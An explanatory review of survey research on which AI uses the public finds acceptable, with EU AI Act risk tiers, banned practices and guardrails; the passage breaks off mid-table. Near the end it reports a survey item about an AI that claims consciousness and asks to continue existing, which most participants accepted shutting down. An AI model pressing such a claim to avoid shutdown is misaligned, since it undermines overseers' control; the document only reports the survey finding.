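# How perceived social impact shapes public acceptability of AI uses, and the case for guardrails

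## What acceptability, social impact, staged release and guardrails mean

The public acceptability of artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people judge that particular uses of it should exist. It varies widely between uses. *Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people which of five jobs an AI should be developed to do, and 83 said yes to an AI that gives IT support but only 38 to one that teaches elementary school. Both systems would take over work that people now do, so worker replacement alone cannot explain the gap. Many people explain such judgments by describing how the use would affect society, including who would lose a job, what children would miss without a human teacher, and how much people would come to depend on the AI. People also raise such concerns when they argue for limits on AI, or guardrails. Researchers use most of these terms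 in more than one sense, so the definitions come first.

### Acceptability, acceptance and rightness

Acceptability is a person's judgement about whether a use of AI should exist, regardless of whether that person would use it. Acceptance is willingness to use an AI system, or actual use of it. Mun and colleagues asked about both, though they call both "acceptability". Of their 100 participants, 63 thought an AI telemarketer should be developed, but 46 would use its service. For an AI teacher, 38 thought it should be developed and 43 would use it, so at least five would use it despite thinking it should not be developed. Figures on how many people use a product are therefore weak evidence about whether the public thinks it should exist.

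People judge an AI use partly by comparing it with going without it. In *Particip-AI*, an earlier survey of 295 people in the United States (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), each participant thought up a use of AI and described the harms and benefits of developing it. Participants then did the same for a world in which nobody ever developed it, before giving a verdict on the use. Their verdicts were more closely related to their ratings of the world without the use than to their ratings of the world with it. Someone may reject a use because they think little would be lost without it, even if they see no great harm in it.

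Ethical acceptability is the separate question of whether a use is in fact right. Surveys can't settle it, because a majority can approve of a use that wrongs a minority or object to one that harms nobody. Arguing that the law should forbid a use therefore takes more than showing that most people object to it.

### Functionality, usage and social impact

Mun and colleagues also had participants complete a sentence about what would reverse their verdict on each use. The researchers sorted these answers, called switching conditions, into three categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

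Functionality covers whether the system itself performs well, is biased or leaks private data. One participant would turn against a medical advice AI if it often failed to diagnose correctly. Usage covers who uses the system, under what supervision and for what purpose. One participant would tolerate an AI that interviews applicants for government benefits if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to people. Social impact covers effects on individuals, communities and society, such as job loss and over-reliance. A participant who approved of an AI lawyer would change sides if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work".

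The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better engineering can reduce wrong diagnoses, and a rule can keep a human official in charge of a decision. But better engineering can increase job loss, because an AI lawyer that works perfectly will displace more lawyers than one that makes mistakes.

Mun and colleagues credit the three headings to two earlier works. In the first, *Particip-AI*, they asked separately about harm from an AI's failures and harm from its misuse, which correspond roughly to functionality and to part of usage. The second, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023), presents a framework for evaluators that grew out of workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. It defines social impact as any effect a system has on people and society, whether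 immediate or long-term, but concentrates on harms that evaluators can measure. It divides social impact by where an evaluator would have to look for it.

Some of it is visible in what they call the base system, before anyone has chosen an application for it. Here they list seven categories:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
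- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content

They divide the other impacts, which appear only among people and in institutions, into five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

Solaiman and colleagues count bias and privacy as social impact, while Mun and colleagues count them as functionality. The two schemes would therefore classify a person who rejects an AI benefits interviewer because it might discriminate differently, and the share of people who "cite social impact" depends partly on the definition a researcher uses. The narrower sense, which excludes bias and privacy, is more useful for explaining public verdicts because it separates a system's faults from the consequences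 of having it. Even in that sense, the category is hard to apply. Mun and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort the answers and checked a sample against human annotators, and social impact was the only dimension on which agreement fell short of the level they call substantial.

Solaiman and colleagues consider only impacts that are already documented or that follow directly from current methods, while survey participants report what they expect to happen, sometimes with systems that do not exist yet. Perceived social impact is a belief about effects, which people can overestimate or underestimate.

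### Cost-benefit and rule-based reasoning

People also differ in how they reason from a concern to a judgment. In cost-benefit reasoning, they judge a use by its expected results, as when a participant in the 2025 survey favoured a medical advice AI because "it gives more people access to medical advice and treatment". In rule-based reasoning, they judge the use as right or wrong in itself. Another participant wrote of the telemarketer: "Having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral." Mun and colleagues liken the first to utilitarian ethics, in which the best outcome decides what is right, and the second to deontological ethics, in which duties and rights do.

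People who worry about AI's social consequences, such as job losses and over-reliance, don't always use cost-benefit reasoning. Mun and colleagues include a complaint about over-reliance on AI among their examples of rule-based rationales. Measuring what people worry about therefore doesn't establish how they reason, or vice versa.

Rule-based reasoning also differs from moralised opposition, which people say they would maintain even if the AI proved safe and beneficial. A participant who writes that "human interaction is better" has given a rule-like reason, but a researcher has to ask whether they would still object if it were proven that children learn more from the machine.

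### Staged release and guardrails

Staged release means giving access to an AI system in steps, with checks between them. According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, developers are meant to use the intervals to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Staged release is one option in a range from systems only the developer can access to fully open systems.

A guardrail is a technical, organisational or legal limit on what an AI system does or how people may use it. Solaiman gives examples at each layer:

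- Technical: filters that block unsafe requests, caps on how much one user can generate, further training that makes a model safer.
- Organisational: codes of conduct, compulsory user accounts, internal rules on what a company must weigh before a release.
- Legal: licences that forbid certain uses and let the owner of the model take violators to court. Statutes belong here too, and a ban is the limiting case.

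She warns that technical tools are no substitute for addressing complex societal problems. A content filter can stop an AI tutor from producing abusive content, but it does not help the teacher the tutor has replaced.

A guardrail's effect also depends on where it sits. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from a system. The model is the trained core, and it becomes a system when someone adds an interface and perhaps a moderation filter or usage logs. Developers can attach guardrails to any of these components. With open weights, however, anyone can download the model's parameters and run the model without the filter. The developer cannot withdraw the parameters afterwards, and Solaiman notes that licences are hard to enforce in such cases because nobody can fully monitor what users do.

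### The EU AI Act's risk tiers and banned uses

The most developed set of legal guardrails is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI uses into four risk tiers, with stricter rules for the higher ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also added new bans. The current tiers are as follows.

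| Tier | Rule | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools | 2 February 2025; newest bans 2 December 2026 |
| High risk | Market access only with rigorous testing, transparency and human supervision | Sorting job applications, scoring exams, robot-assisted surgery | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
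| Limited risk | Duty to tell people, for instance that AI generated the content | Chatbots, image generators | 2 August 2026; generators already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Minimal risk | No duties under the tiers | Spam filters, video games | – |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices:

1. harmful manipulation and deception
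2. harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
3. social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character
4. predicting that an individual will commit a crime
5. untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases
6. emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions
7. sorting people by biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
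8. real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes as subject to limited exceptions
9. generating sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Some guides, including *Digital Omnibus on AI*, count ten because the legal text lists the two halves of the last item as separate points.

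That last item took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers systems built for the purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. The European Union says these safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A general-purpose generator's legality can therefore depend on its technical guardrails.

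Of the two uses described at the beginning, the Act would normally treat the IT support assistant as a chatbot with a duty of disclosure. An AI teacher is not banned, but one that assessed its pupils would very probably fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used to steer a pupil's learning. The Act and the survey participants therefore both treat the teacher as the more serious case, but for different reasons. The European Commission justifies the high-risk tier by dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the education entry by the effect such systems can have on a person's access to education and later career. It does not list the loss of contact with a human teacher among these reasons.

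The Commission describes unacceptable risk as a clear threat to people's "safety, livelihoods and rights", yet none of the nine bans concerns replacing workers, and the high-risk entry on employment covers tools for hiring and managing staff. Software that screens a telemarketer's job application is therefore subject to strict duties, while software that does the telemarketer's job may be subject to little more than a duty to disclose that it is an AI.

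### Terms for reading the surveys

A representative sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, usually through random selection, weighting of the answers or both. It allows an estimate for the whole population, within a margin of error. A diverse sample need not match the population. For *Particip-AI*, Mun and colleagues sought equal numbers from five ethnic categories, and about 30% of their participants were White, far below the share in the US population. The 2025 survey stratified its recruitment similarly, so its 83 and 38 approvals out of 100 are poor estimates of what the whole public thinks. The gap between them is better evidence, because the same people judged both uses.

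A regression coefficient is the change in an answer associated with a one-step increase in one factor, with the other factors in the model held fixed. In the 2025 survey, a separate group of 97 people judged five health uses, each at a different level of risk under the AI Act, from suggesting healthier ingredients (lowest) to giving medical advice (highest). Mun and colleagues coded "should be developed" as 1 and "should not" as −1, and found a coefficient of −0.11 for risk. Each step up in risk therefore goes with between five and six fewer approvals per hundred people, or about 22 fewer from the lowest level to the highest. The coefficient does not establish that risk caused the drop, because medical advice also differs from a recipe tip in other ways, any of which could explain the result.

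The share of variance explained is the proportion of the disagreement in a set of answers that a factor accounts for. Suppose four people rate an AI teacher 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten. The average is 5, and the squared distances from it (9, 1, 1 and 9) add up to 20. Suppose also that the two low raters expect children to lose human contact and the two high raters do not. Guessing each pair's average, 3 for the low raters and 7 for the high raters, misses every rating by 1, so the squared misses add up to 4. The belief therefore explains 16 of the original 20 units, or 80% of the variance. "Explains" is a statistical term here and does not imply cause, since the figure would be the same if people disliked the AI teacher first and found the reason afterwards.

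In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between proposals whose features vary at random. For example, one proposed rule for AI tutors might require an annual audit and a teacher in the room, while the other requires only the audit. Because the features are randomized, researchers can estimate a feature's effect on these choices by comparing how often participants pick proposals with and without it. The estimate applies to the features and alternatives offered, and the choices are hypothetical.

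## Surveys that ask people to explain their verdicts

People who reject an AI teacher may distrust the machine, dislike how a school might use it, or fear its effects on children and teachers. To find out which, some researchers ask people for a verdict and then ask them to explain it in their own words. The most detailed survey of this kind is from 2025, by Mun and colleagues, with 83 approvals in 100 for AI IT support and 38 in 100 for an AI teacher. They concluded that social impact was more evident in people's thinking about unacceptable uses, and that AI with significant social implications therefore needs guardrails. The first claim is empirical and holds up only partly.

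### How the 2025 survey worked

Mun and colleagues recruited 197 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person to judge one of two sets of AI uses. One group of 100 judged five labour-replacement uses: an AI lawyer, elementary school teacher, IT support specialist, telemarketer, and interviewer who decides whether applicants qualify for government benefits. The other 97 judged five personal health uses: medical advice, lifestyle coaching, summaries of health research, meal planning, and healthier substitutes for favourite foods.

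For each use, participants said yes or no to developing the technology and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then gave their reason and described what would reverse their verdict. Last, they said whether they would ever use the system themselves and how confident they were. Because participants gave their verdict before their reason, some of the reasons may be after-the-fact justifications, and researchers cannot use this design to tell them apart from the reasons that led to the verdict.

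The researchers described every system as fluent, connected to the internet and equipped with "expert-level knowledge". The AI teacher would teach academic skills online. Participants were therefore judging a more capable system than many of them had probably used, though their answers show that plenty of them did not assume it had this expertise.

The two sets also had different origins, which matters for any comparison between them. For the labour set, the researchers used an official US list of occupations and picked jobs that involve little physical work and span five levels of education. For the health set, they adapted ideas that members of the public had written in earlier studies, including *Particip-AI*. The health uses therefore began as things at least one person wanted, whereas the labour uses, such as an AI telemarketer, did not come from anyone's request.

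### Verdicts on the ten uses

Mun and colleagues scored each yes as 1 and each no as −1, and published the averages. If the average is m, the share who said yes is (m + 1)/2. The teacher's average of −0.24 means that 38% said yes, and the 0.66 for IT support means that 83% did. The table shows all ten averages as percentages, along with the share of answers that used only cost-benefit reasoning.

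| Use | Should be developed | Would use it | Cost-benefit reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT support | 83% | 89% | 91% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% | 86% |
| Benefits interviewer | 58% | 61% | 72% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% | 73% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% | 64% |
| Meal planning | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| Healthier food substitutes | 90% | 79% | 92% |
| Health research summaries | 89% | 80% | 88% |
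| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% | 87% |
| Medical advice | 67% | 62% | 80% |

Overall, 59% of the verdicts on labour-replacement uses were favourable, compared with 84% of those on health uses. Some of that 25-point gap may come from how the researchers chose the uses, so worker replacement may not explain all of it. The differences within the labour set are more reliable because the same 100 people judged all five jobs.

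The reasons for them are less clear. The researchers report that approval falls as a job requires more education, by about four approvals per hundred for each step up (a coefficient of −0.08). But the rates don't fall steadily: in order of required education, from the telemarketer to the lawyer, they are 63%, 58%, 83%, 38% and 52%. The researchers suggest that the teacher's low score reflects concerns specific to care work. That may well be right, but the teacher is the only job on the list that consists of looking after children, and one job is too few to show what is distinctive about care work.

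Participants' average confidence in their development verdict was between 3.75 and 4.10 out of 5 for every use. Among the labour uses, it was highest for the AI teacher. Participants split almost evenly over the AI lawyer, and most were fairly sure of their verdicts. Men and frequent users of generative AI approved more often than others.

### Cost-benefit and rule-based reasons

Mun and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 985 reasons people gave for their verdicts and 985 conditions under which they would change them. For every use, most answers relied on expected results. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the AI teacher, at 30% of answers, followed by the lawyer at 22% and the benefits interviewer at 20%. It made up 8% of answers for IT support.

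People who reasoned from rules were more likely to reject an AI use, while those who weighed costs and benefits were more likely to approve it. On the scale from −1 to 1, the coefficients were −0.46 for rule-based reasoning and 0.32 for cost-benefit reasoning, or about 23 fewer and 16 more approvals per hundred people, respectively. Those who reasoned from rules were also somewhat more confident in their verdicts.

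At least 26 of the 100 participants rejected the AI teacher because of the results they expected, not on principle. In total, 62 participants rejected it, but only 36 of the 100 gave an answer that was not purely cost-benefit.

The rule-based label is also broader than its name suggests. One of the researchers' examples is "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly", a claim about how learning works that a trial could test. Another participant objected that the AI "would not have human sympathy", which mixes a belief about machines with a view of what a good teacher or adviser owes people. So the −0.46 measures how often people who wrote in this way said no, without separating moral objection from pessimism about results.

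Mun and colleagues also conclude that people agree more when they reason in the same way. IT support and meal planning had the highest or nearly the highest shares of cost-benefit reasoning, and the least disagreement. The telemarketer does not fit this pattern well, since 86% of the answers about it were purely cost-benefit, yet it produced the widest disagreement of all ten uses once verdicts were weighted by confidence. The pattern could also arise even if shared reasoning did nothing to produce agreement, because approval tends to come with cost-benefit reasons, and votes are bound to be less divided on a use that nearly everyone approves of.

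The researchers also looked for care, fairness, authority, purity and loyalty, five values from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. They dropped loyalty because it rarely came up. Care, meaning compassion and a dislike of others' suffering, was the most common, appearing in 48% of answers overall and 69% of those about the teacher.

Mentioning care had no clear relation to the verdict, because people cited it both for and against AI uses. One participant wanted the AI teacher because it "could give elementary schooling to children who are bed ridden". Another favoured the lifestyle coach because it might improve people's health, but would turn against it if "it caused harm to even one person". To predict whether someone who cares about children's welfare wants an AI to teach children, you would also need to know whether they think it would help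 or harm them. Mentioning fairness was associated with approval (0.14), and mentioning authority with rejection (−0.20). Fairness featured in 66% of answers about the benefits interviewer, which one participant thought "might be less biased".

### What would change people's minds

The switching conditions come closest to showing what people mean by social impact. Jobs are the most obvious theme. One person who approved of the AI teacher would change their mind if the purpose "was to replace teachers with the ai to save money". Another, who opposed the telemarketer and worked in an overlapping industry, saw it as "a threat to my job security". The second person was concerned about their own livelihood, while the first was concerned about what a school might do with a system they otherwise liked, so a coder could reasonably have filed that answer under usage too.

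Mun and colleagues report that, across all ten uses, 53% of answers concerned functionality, 40% usage and 36% social impact, with some answers falling into more than one category. Another 7% fitted none of these, for instance because the person would not change their verdict.

These totals are inconsistent. The researchers report social impact at 45% for the labour set and 37% for the health set. The overall share should lie between the two, but it is given as 36%. Their chart of answers by use shows that the 36% is correct and the 37% is wrong, since social impact averages 26% across the health uses. The 37% seems to be the health figure for usage, copied to the wrong place. The 53% for functionality overall also looks like a mistake, since that is the health figure alone and the average for all ten uses is 48%.

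The next table uses the numbers in the chart. Its last two columns show how many people who approved of a use, and how many who rejected it, named social impact as something that would change their mind.

| Use | Functionality | Usage | Social impact | Social impact, approvers | Social impact, rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT support | 49% | 29% | 49% | 37 of 83 | 12 of 17 |
| Telemarketer | 19% | 42% | 47% | 25 of 63 | 22 of 37 |
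| Benefits interviewer | 57% | 44% | 44% | 24 of 58 | 20 of 42 |
| Lawyer | 63% | 46% | 32% | 16 of 52 | 16 of 48 |
| Elementary school teacher | 30% | 56% | 54% | 16 of 38 | 38 of 62 |
| All labour-replacement uses | 44% | 43% | 45% | 40% | 52% |
| All health uses | 53% | 38% | 26% | 26% | 30% |

The correction strengthens the case for social impact in one respect. It widens the gap between the labour and health sets from the 8 points implied by the published figures to 19. People do think about society more when a use would take over somebody's job.

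In another respect, it weakens the case. Within the labour set, social impact leads functionality and usage by less than two points, so the three are practically level. The average also hides large differences between jobs. For the AI lawyer, 63% of answers named functionality and only 32% social impact, even though lawyers could lose their jobs as easily as IT staff. Participants had read that the AI lawyer had expert-level knowledge, yet most still made their verdict depend on how well it worked.

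The AI teacher shows the opposite pattern. Of the 62 people who rejected it, 38 said social impact could win them over, 36 named usage, and 15 named functionality. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough for most of them, who wanted the AI teacher to benefit society or wanted limits on how schools use it.

In the labour set, people who rejected an AI use named social impact more often than those who approved of it (52% versus 40%). This holds for each of the five jobs, though the difference is trivial for the lawyer. The comparison is complicated because the two groups were answering opposite questions, and both kinds of answer can count as social impact. Someone who rejects the AI teacher says what would make it acceptable, which might be proof that it helps children nobody else will teach, while someone who approves says what would make it unacceptable, such as mass layoffs.

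IT support is the more serious problem for the idea that social impact explains which uses people reject. Forty-nine people cited social impact for IT support and 54 did for the teacher, although the verdicts on the two uses were nearly reversed. Of the 83 people who approved of IT support, 37 would withdraw their approval if its effects on society turned out badly. Counting mentions of social impact therefore does not show how heavily it weighs against a use. A survey would also have to ask how good or bad people expect the impact to be.

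### The regression results

Mun and colleagues tested the same relation with a regression that included reasons, values and switching conditions together. They ran it on the plain verdict and on the verdict multiplied by confidence, which ranges from −5 (a very confident no) to 5 (a very confident yes). On the weighted scale, people who named social impact gave verdicts 0.39 points lower, a statistically significant but small difference. On the plain verdict, the coefficient was −0.08, or about four fewer approvals per hundred, and was not significant. Its standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved the estimate, was 0.04, so the result was close to the usual threshold for significance and a larger sample might well have crossed it.

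A neighbouring result in the same model looks like a mistake, which affects how to read the others. The researchers report that people who name usage as their switching condition approve more often (0.12), but their chart shows the reverse, with usage appearing in 58% of the rejections in the labour set and 33% of the approvals. The coefficient's standard error is 0.01, far smaller than for any other label in the model, and the entry is blank for one outcome, the would-use answer multiplied by confidence.

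All of this would make sense if the variable called "usage" in the calculation was the would-use answer, not the label for the switching condition. The blank would be there because a variable can't predict itself. If so, every other coefficient in the model is a comparison among people who were equally willing to use the system. The model would then probably understate how closely reasons go with verdicts, because people who dislike a use for some reason are often also unwilling to use it. The simple counts in the table don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the present question.

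### How reliable the labels are

All these figures depend on how GPT-4o labelled people's written answers. To check its labels, three annotators labelled 100 answers independently, then agreed on a reference set through discussion. The model matched the reference set in 98 of 100 cases on cost-benefit reasoning, 85 on functionality, 83 on usage and 75 on social impact.

Some matches would happen by luck, so Mun and colleagues used a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest value it could have had. For social impact, the observed agreement was 75% and the expected agreement was 42%, which gives (0.75 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.57, the lowest score of any label. With only 100 answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.74.

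If the model mislabels answers at random, the errors blur differences between groups of answers more than they create them, so the gap between 45% and 26% would be real and perhaps larger than it looks. But the gap could be partly an artefact if the model tends to label any answer that mentions a job as being about social impact, which would inflate the figures for the labour set in particular. The three conditions within the labour set are all within two points of each other, so their order should carry no weight.

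### Listing harms and benefits makes little difference

If people form their verdicts by adding up consequences, making them spell out those consequences might change their verdicts. The researchers tried this in a further survey of about 200 people, each of whom judged a single use. Participants gave a verdict and then described the benefits of having the system, the harm it could do through misuse and failure, and the benefits and harms of never developing it. They also named the groups who would gain or lose most and rated the size of each effect. Then they gave their verdict again.

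Verdicts on almost all the uses stayed about the same after the exercise, but the lifestyle coach lost support. Only about 20 people judged it, though, and with ten uses and several ways of measuring the verdict, one or two statistically significant changes could easily come up by chance.

The result could mean that people had already taken the main consequences into account, so writing them down added nothing. It could also mean that their verdicts had some other basis and the list of consequences was a by-product. The survey results fit both explanations. They are evidence against the idea that people object to AI uses because they haven't stopped to think about the benefits, since a few minutes of structured thought about benefits and harms did not noticeably increase support for the rejected uses.

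### Uses that people think up themselves

The format of that further survey comes from *Particip-AI*, whose participants judged uses they had proposed themselves. They mostly proposed uses for personal life and for society, whereas most AI development at the time concentrated on business. This gives some context for the low scores in the labour set, since an AI that does a telemarketer's job is the sort of product a company would want and is unlike most of what these participants proposed.

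When everyone judges a different use, as in *Particip-AI*, researchers can't tell whether two people disagree about the same thing. A fixed list solves that problem, but the researchers' choice of uses then limits which concerns come up. The five office and service jobs on this list will prompt worries about employment, but few about war, policing or elections. The 36% for social impact is an average over these five jobs.

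The main 2025 survey also did not ask people to rate a world without each use, although in *Particip-AI* that rating was the better guide to participants' verdicts. People's views on going without a use may partly explain why IT support and the teacher could draw so many similar mentions of social impact but such different verdicts. People may think that children lose little without an AI teacher, but that they themselves lose something every week without quick help for a broken computer. This is a guess, but a survey could check it by asking both questions about both uses.

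### Support for others' use

A more recent survey asked in a different way whether an AI should exist. In April 2026, Mathur, Liang and colleagues questioned 200 adults in the United States about chatbots and robots that can read a social situation and respond to it (*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, 2026). Some of the researchers, including Mun, had also worked on the 2025 survey, and both surveys recruited participants through Prolific. The two surveys are therefore not independent, and neither sample is representative of the country.

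Participants read about four situations. Two were set in the home, where an agent suggests a break when it detects that you are overwhelmed with work, or raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. Two were set in a hospital, where it gives directions to someone who looks confused, or monitors a patient's emotional state and alerts the care team to distress. In each situation, the agent was presented as a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a robot that a person controls remotely. For all twelve combinations, participants rated whether they would seek the service out, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad that it existed for others who wanted it.

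Respondents were far more willing to support these agents for other people than to seek them out for themselves, a difference Mathur and colleagues call the support-adoption gap. The 2025 survey found a smaller gap in the same direction for health uses, with 84% of verdicts in favour of developing the system and 75% in favour of using it. For labour uses, both figures were 59%.

The wording accounts for some of the difference. In 2025, participants could say yes to using a system even if they expected to use it very rarely. Seeking out a service is a much stronger commitment, and the researchers point out that people may decline simply because they don't need it. For example, someone whose parents are young and healthy doesn't need a fall alarm but has no reason to oppose one.

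People's reasons for avoiding AI can also differ from their reasons for thinking that a use should not exist. Jacob Steffen, Taylor Wells and other professors at Brigham Young University studied people who are reluctant to use generative AI and found that their top concerns were safety, ethics and unreliability, according to the university. Unreliability is a good reason not to use a tool but a weaker reason to keep it from other people, who can decide for themselves whether to put up with the errors.

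Mathur and colleagues told participants to assume that each agent performs at least as well as an average human, so that they would judge the situation itself and not worry about competence. This is cleaner than mentioning expert-level knowledge in a description, as the 2025 survey did, and leaving people to believe it or not. But before answering an open question about their concerns, participants also read that the agents would store and process data about their interactions. Any privacy worries in their answers are partly a response to that information.

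The question about being glad has a more basic limit as evidence of the link between social impact and acceptability. It is about a service "for others who wanted to use it", which directs attention to willing users rather than to a nurse whose work changes when a machine watches the patients, or a patient who would have preferred the nurse. The survey also offered no comparison with a human doing the same job. Participants could be glad that an agent exists for those who want it and still object if a hospital used it to cut staff. Similarly, the 2025 participants who approved of AI IT support did so on condition that it did not do too much damage.

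## Studies that rate many uses and predict which are rejected

Open-ended answers show which concerns come to mind but not how much each one matters, and a list of ten uses is too short to work that out. Some researchers therefore ask people to rate dozens of uses on the same few scales, then check which ratings go with rejection. The resulting formulas fit the public's average judgments very closely, but it is much less certain that they explain those judgments. None of the formulas includes social impact as a separate factor.

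### One hundred uses and five qualities

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, listed 100 things people might do with AI or to it. Fifty are personal, such as letting AI order the groceries or having a romantic relationship with a robot. The other fifty are organisational, such as having AI write staff schedules or determine criminal sentences. The researchers surveyed 589 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific to match the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant judged 12 uses drawn at random from either the personal or the organisational set, so about 70 people judged each use.

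For each use, participants ticked whether they thought it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability. They could tick any number of these descriptions. They then rated how acceptable the use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. A use's score on each quality is the share of participants who ticked that description, so a risk score of 0.94 means 94% called the use risky.

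The average ratings cover most of the scale, from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. AI sentencing without human review averaged 1.85, hiring without human review 2.73, drug discovery 4.89 and staff scheduling 5.70.

In a pilot survey, 120 people rated 88 uses on twelve candidate qualities, and the researchers kept the five that best predicted acceptability. Some predictive success in the main survey was therefore to be expected, although that survey had a new sample and about a third of its uses were new.

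### How well the qualities predict acceptability

Eriksson and colleagues tested the five qualities by leave-one-out prediction. For each of the 100 uses, they fitted a formula to the other 99 and used it to predict the average acceptability of the one left out. Because no use helps to predict itself, a formula that only fit the quirks of the list would predict poorly.

The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance between uses. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so the other three qualities added about 22 percentage points. For example, people saw similar risk and benefit in having AI answer their social invitations and in having it write a more attractive dating profile, but 84% called the dating profile dishonest, compared with 29% for the automatic replies. The dating profile also scored lower for acceptability, at 3.23 compared with 4.43 for the replies.

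The researchers also fitted separate formulas for personal uses, organisational uses and the treatment of AI. The formula for organisational uses starts at 5.92 and adds or subtracts an amount for each quality. The calculation for nuclear launch decisions is as follows.

| Quality | Share who ticked it | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.94 | −1.64 | −1.542 |
| Benefit | 0.08 | 1.05 | +0.084 |
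| Dishonesty | 0.38 | −2.27 | −0.863 |
| Unnaturalness | 0.62 | −2.62 | −1.624 |
| Reduced accountability | 0.64 | −0.99 | −0.634 |
| Total | | | −4.579 |

Subtracting 4.579 from 5.92 gives 1.34, close to the actual 1.31. This checks the model's fit rather than its ability to forecast, because nuclear launch is one of the 40 uses from which the researchers estimated the coefficients. The example also shows that a use can come last overall without coming last on any single quality. More people ticked "risky" for conventional weapons than for nuclear launch, and more ticked "unnatural" for romance with a robot.

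The weights differ between domains. For personal uses, benefit has the largest coefficient (2.72) and reduced accountability hardly matters (−0.11), perhaps because people don't have to answer to the public for personal choices such as a grocery order. For organisational uses, accountability matters and the coefficient for benefit is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People may still care about what organisations achieve with AI. Uses that many people call beneficial are seldom ones they call unnatural (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 none), which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two ratings.

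### What the 91.4% does not mean

The 91.4% figure applies to average judgments of each use. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual judgments lies between uses. The rest comes from differences in how strict people are in general, disagreements about particular uses, and chance. The formula therefore explains about a third of the variation in individual answers (91.4% of 36.7%). It can predict that the public will dislike AI judges in small claims cases, but is much less able to predict whether a given person will.

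The figure also does not show that the qualities cause the acceptability ratings. The same people ticked the boxes and then rated acceptability, so some may have ticked "risky" or "dishonest" because they already disliked the use.

Eriksson and colleagues ran a stricter check to address this objection. For each use, they split the raters into those who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two groups' quality scores with equal weight. This kept a use from scoring high on risk merely because most of its raters were against it. With these scores, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variance, slightly below the 50% threshold the researchers had set in advance for their main test.

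The check is probably too strict, because it removes part of a real effect if some people reject a use over a risk that others miss. It also relies on very few answers for the uses with the most one-sided answers, such as AI nuclear launch decisions, which hardly anyone finds acceptable. So 46.6% is better read as a cautious estimate than as the true figure, but the gap between it and 91.4% shows how much the result depends on who does the rating.

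Supporters and opponents largely agreed on which uses are riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduce accountability more (0.66), but they hardly agreed on which are more beneficial (0.20). This fits the open answers about AI teachers, where people on both sides appealed to children's welfare. Either people disagree about whether a use is acceptable because they disagree about its benefits, or deciding whether it is acceptable affects how they see its benefits more than how they see its risks.

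The formula is also more useful for showing which qualities accompany rejection than for predicting whether people will accept a new use. To make that prediction, a company or regulator would first have to survey people on the use's five qualities, and could ask about acceptability in the same survey.

Finally, 20 of the 100 items concern how people treat AI systems, including the item that came first. Participants rejected deceiving an AI or forcing it past its safety limits, but they mostly accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24). The formula for these items explains less of the variance (87%) than the formulas for personal uses (94%) and organisational uses (97%), so these items don't inflate the headline result. But because they concern conduct towards AI, they are of little help to a regulator deciding which uses to allow.

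### How far the five qualities capture social impact

None of the five boxes mentions jobs, human contact, dependence or inequality. "It is risky" doesn't specify who bears the risk, and "it creates benefit to someone" could refer to a patient or a shareholder. The box for reduced accountability comes closest to naming a social effect, since it concerns whether anyone answers for a decision. Participants who expected an AI use to damage society had to express that through boxes made for other purposes.

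Four of the organisational uses are similar to the labour-replacement uses in Mun and colleagues' 2025 survey. The table gives the share of people who ticked each quality and compares the formula's result with the actual average.

| Use | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in roles people find tedious | 23% | 87% | 5% | 9% | 40% | 5.71 | 5.40 |
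| Customer service without human involvement | 22% | 67% | 9% | 25% | 55% | 4.86 | 5.12 |
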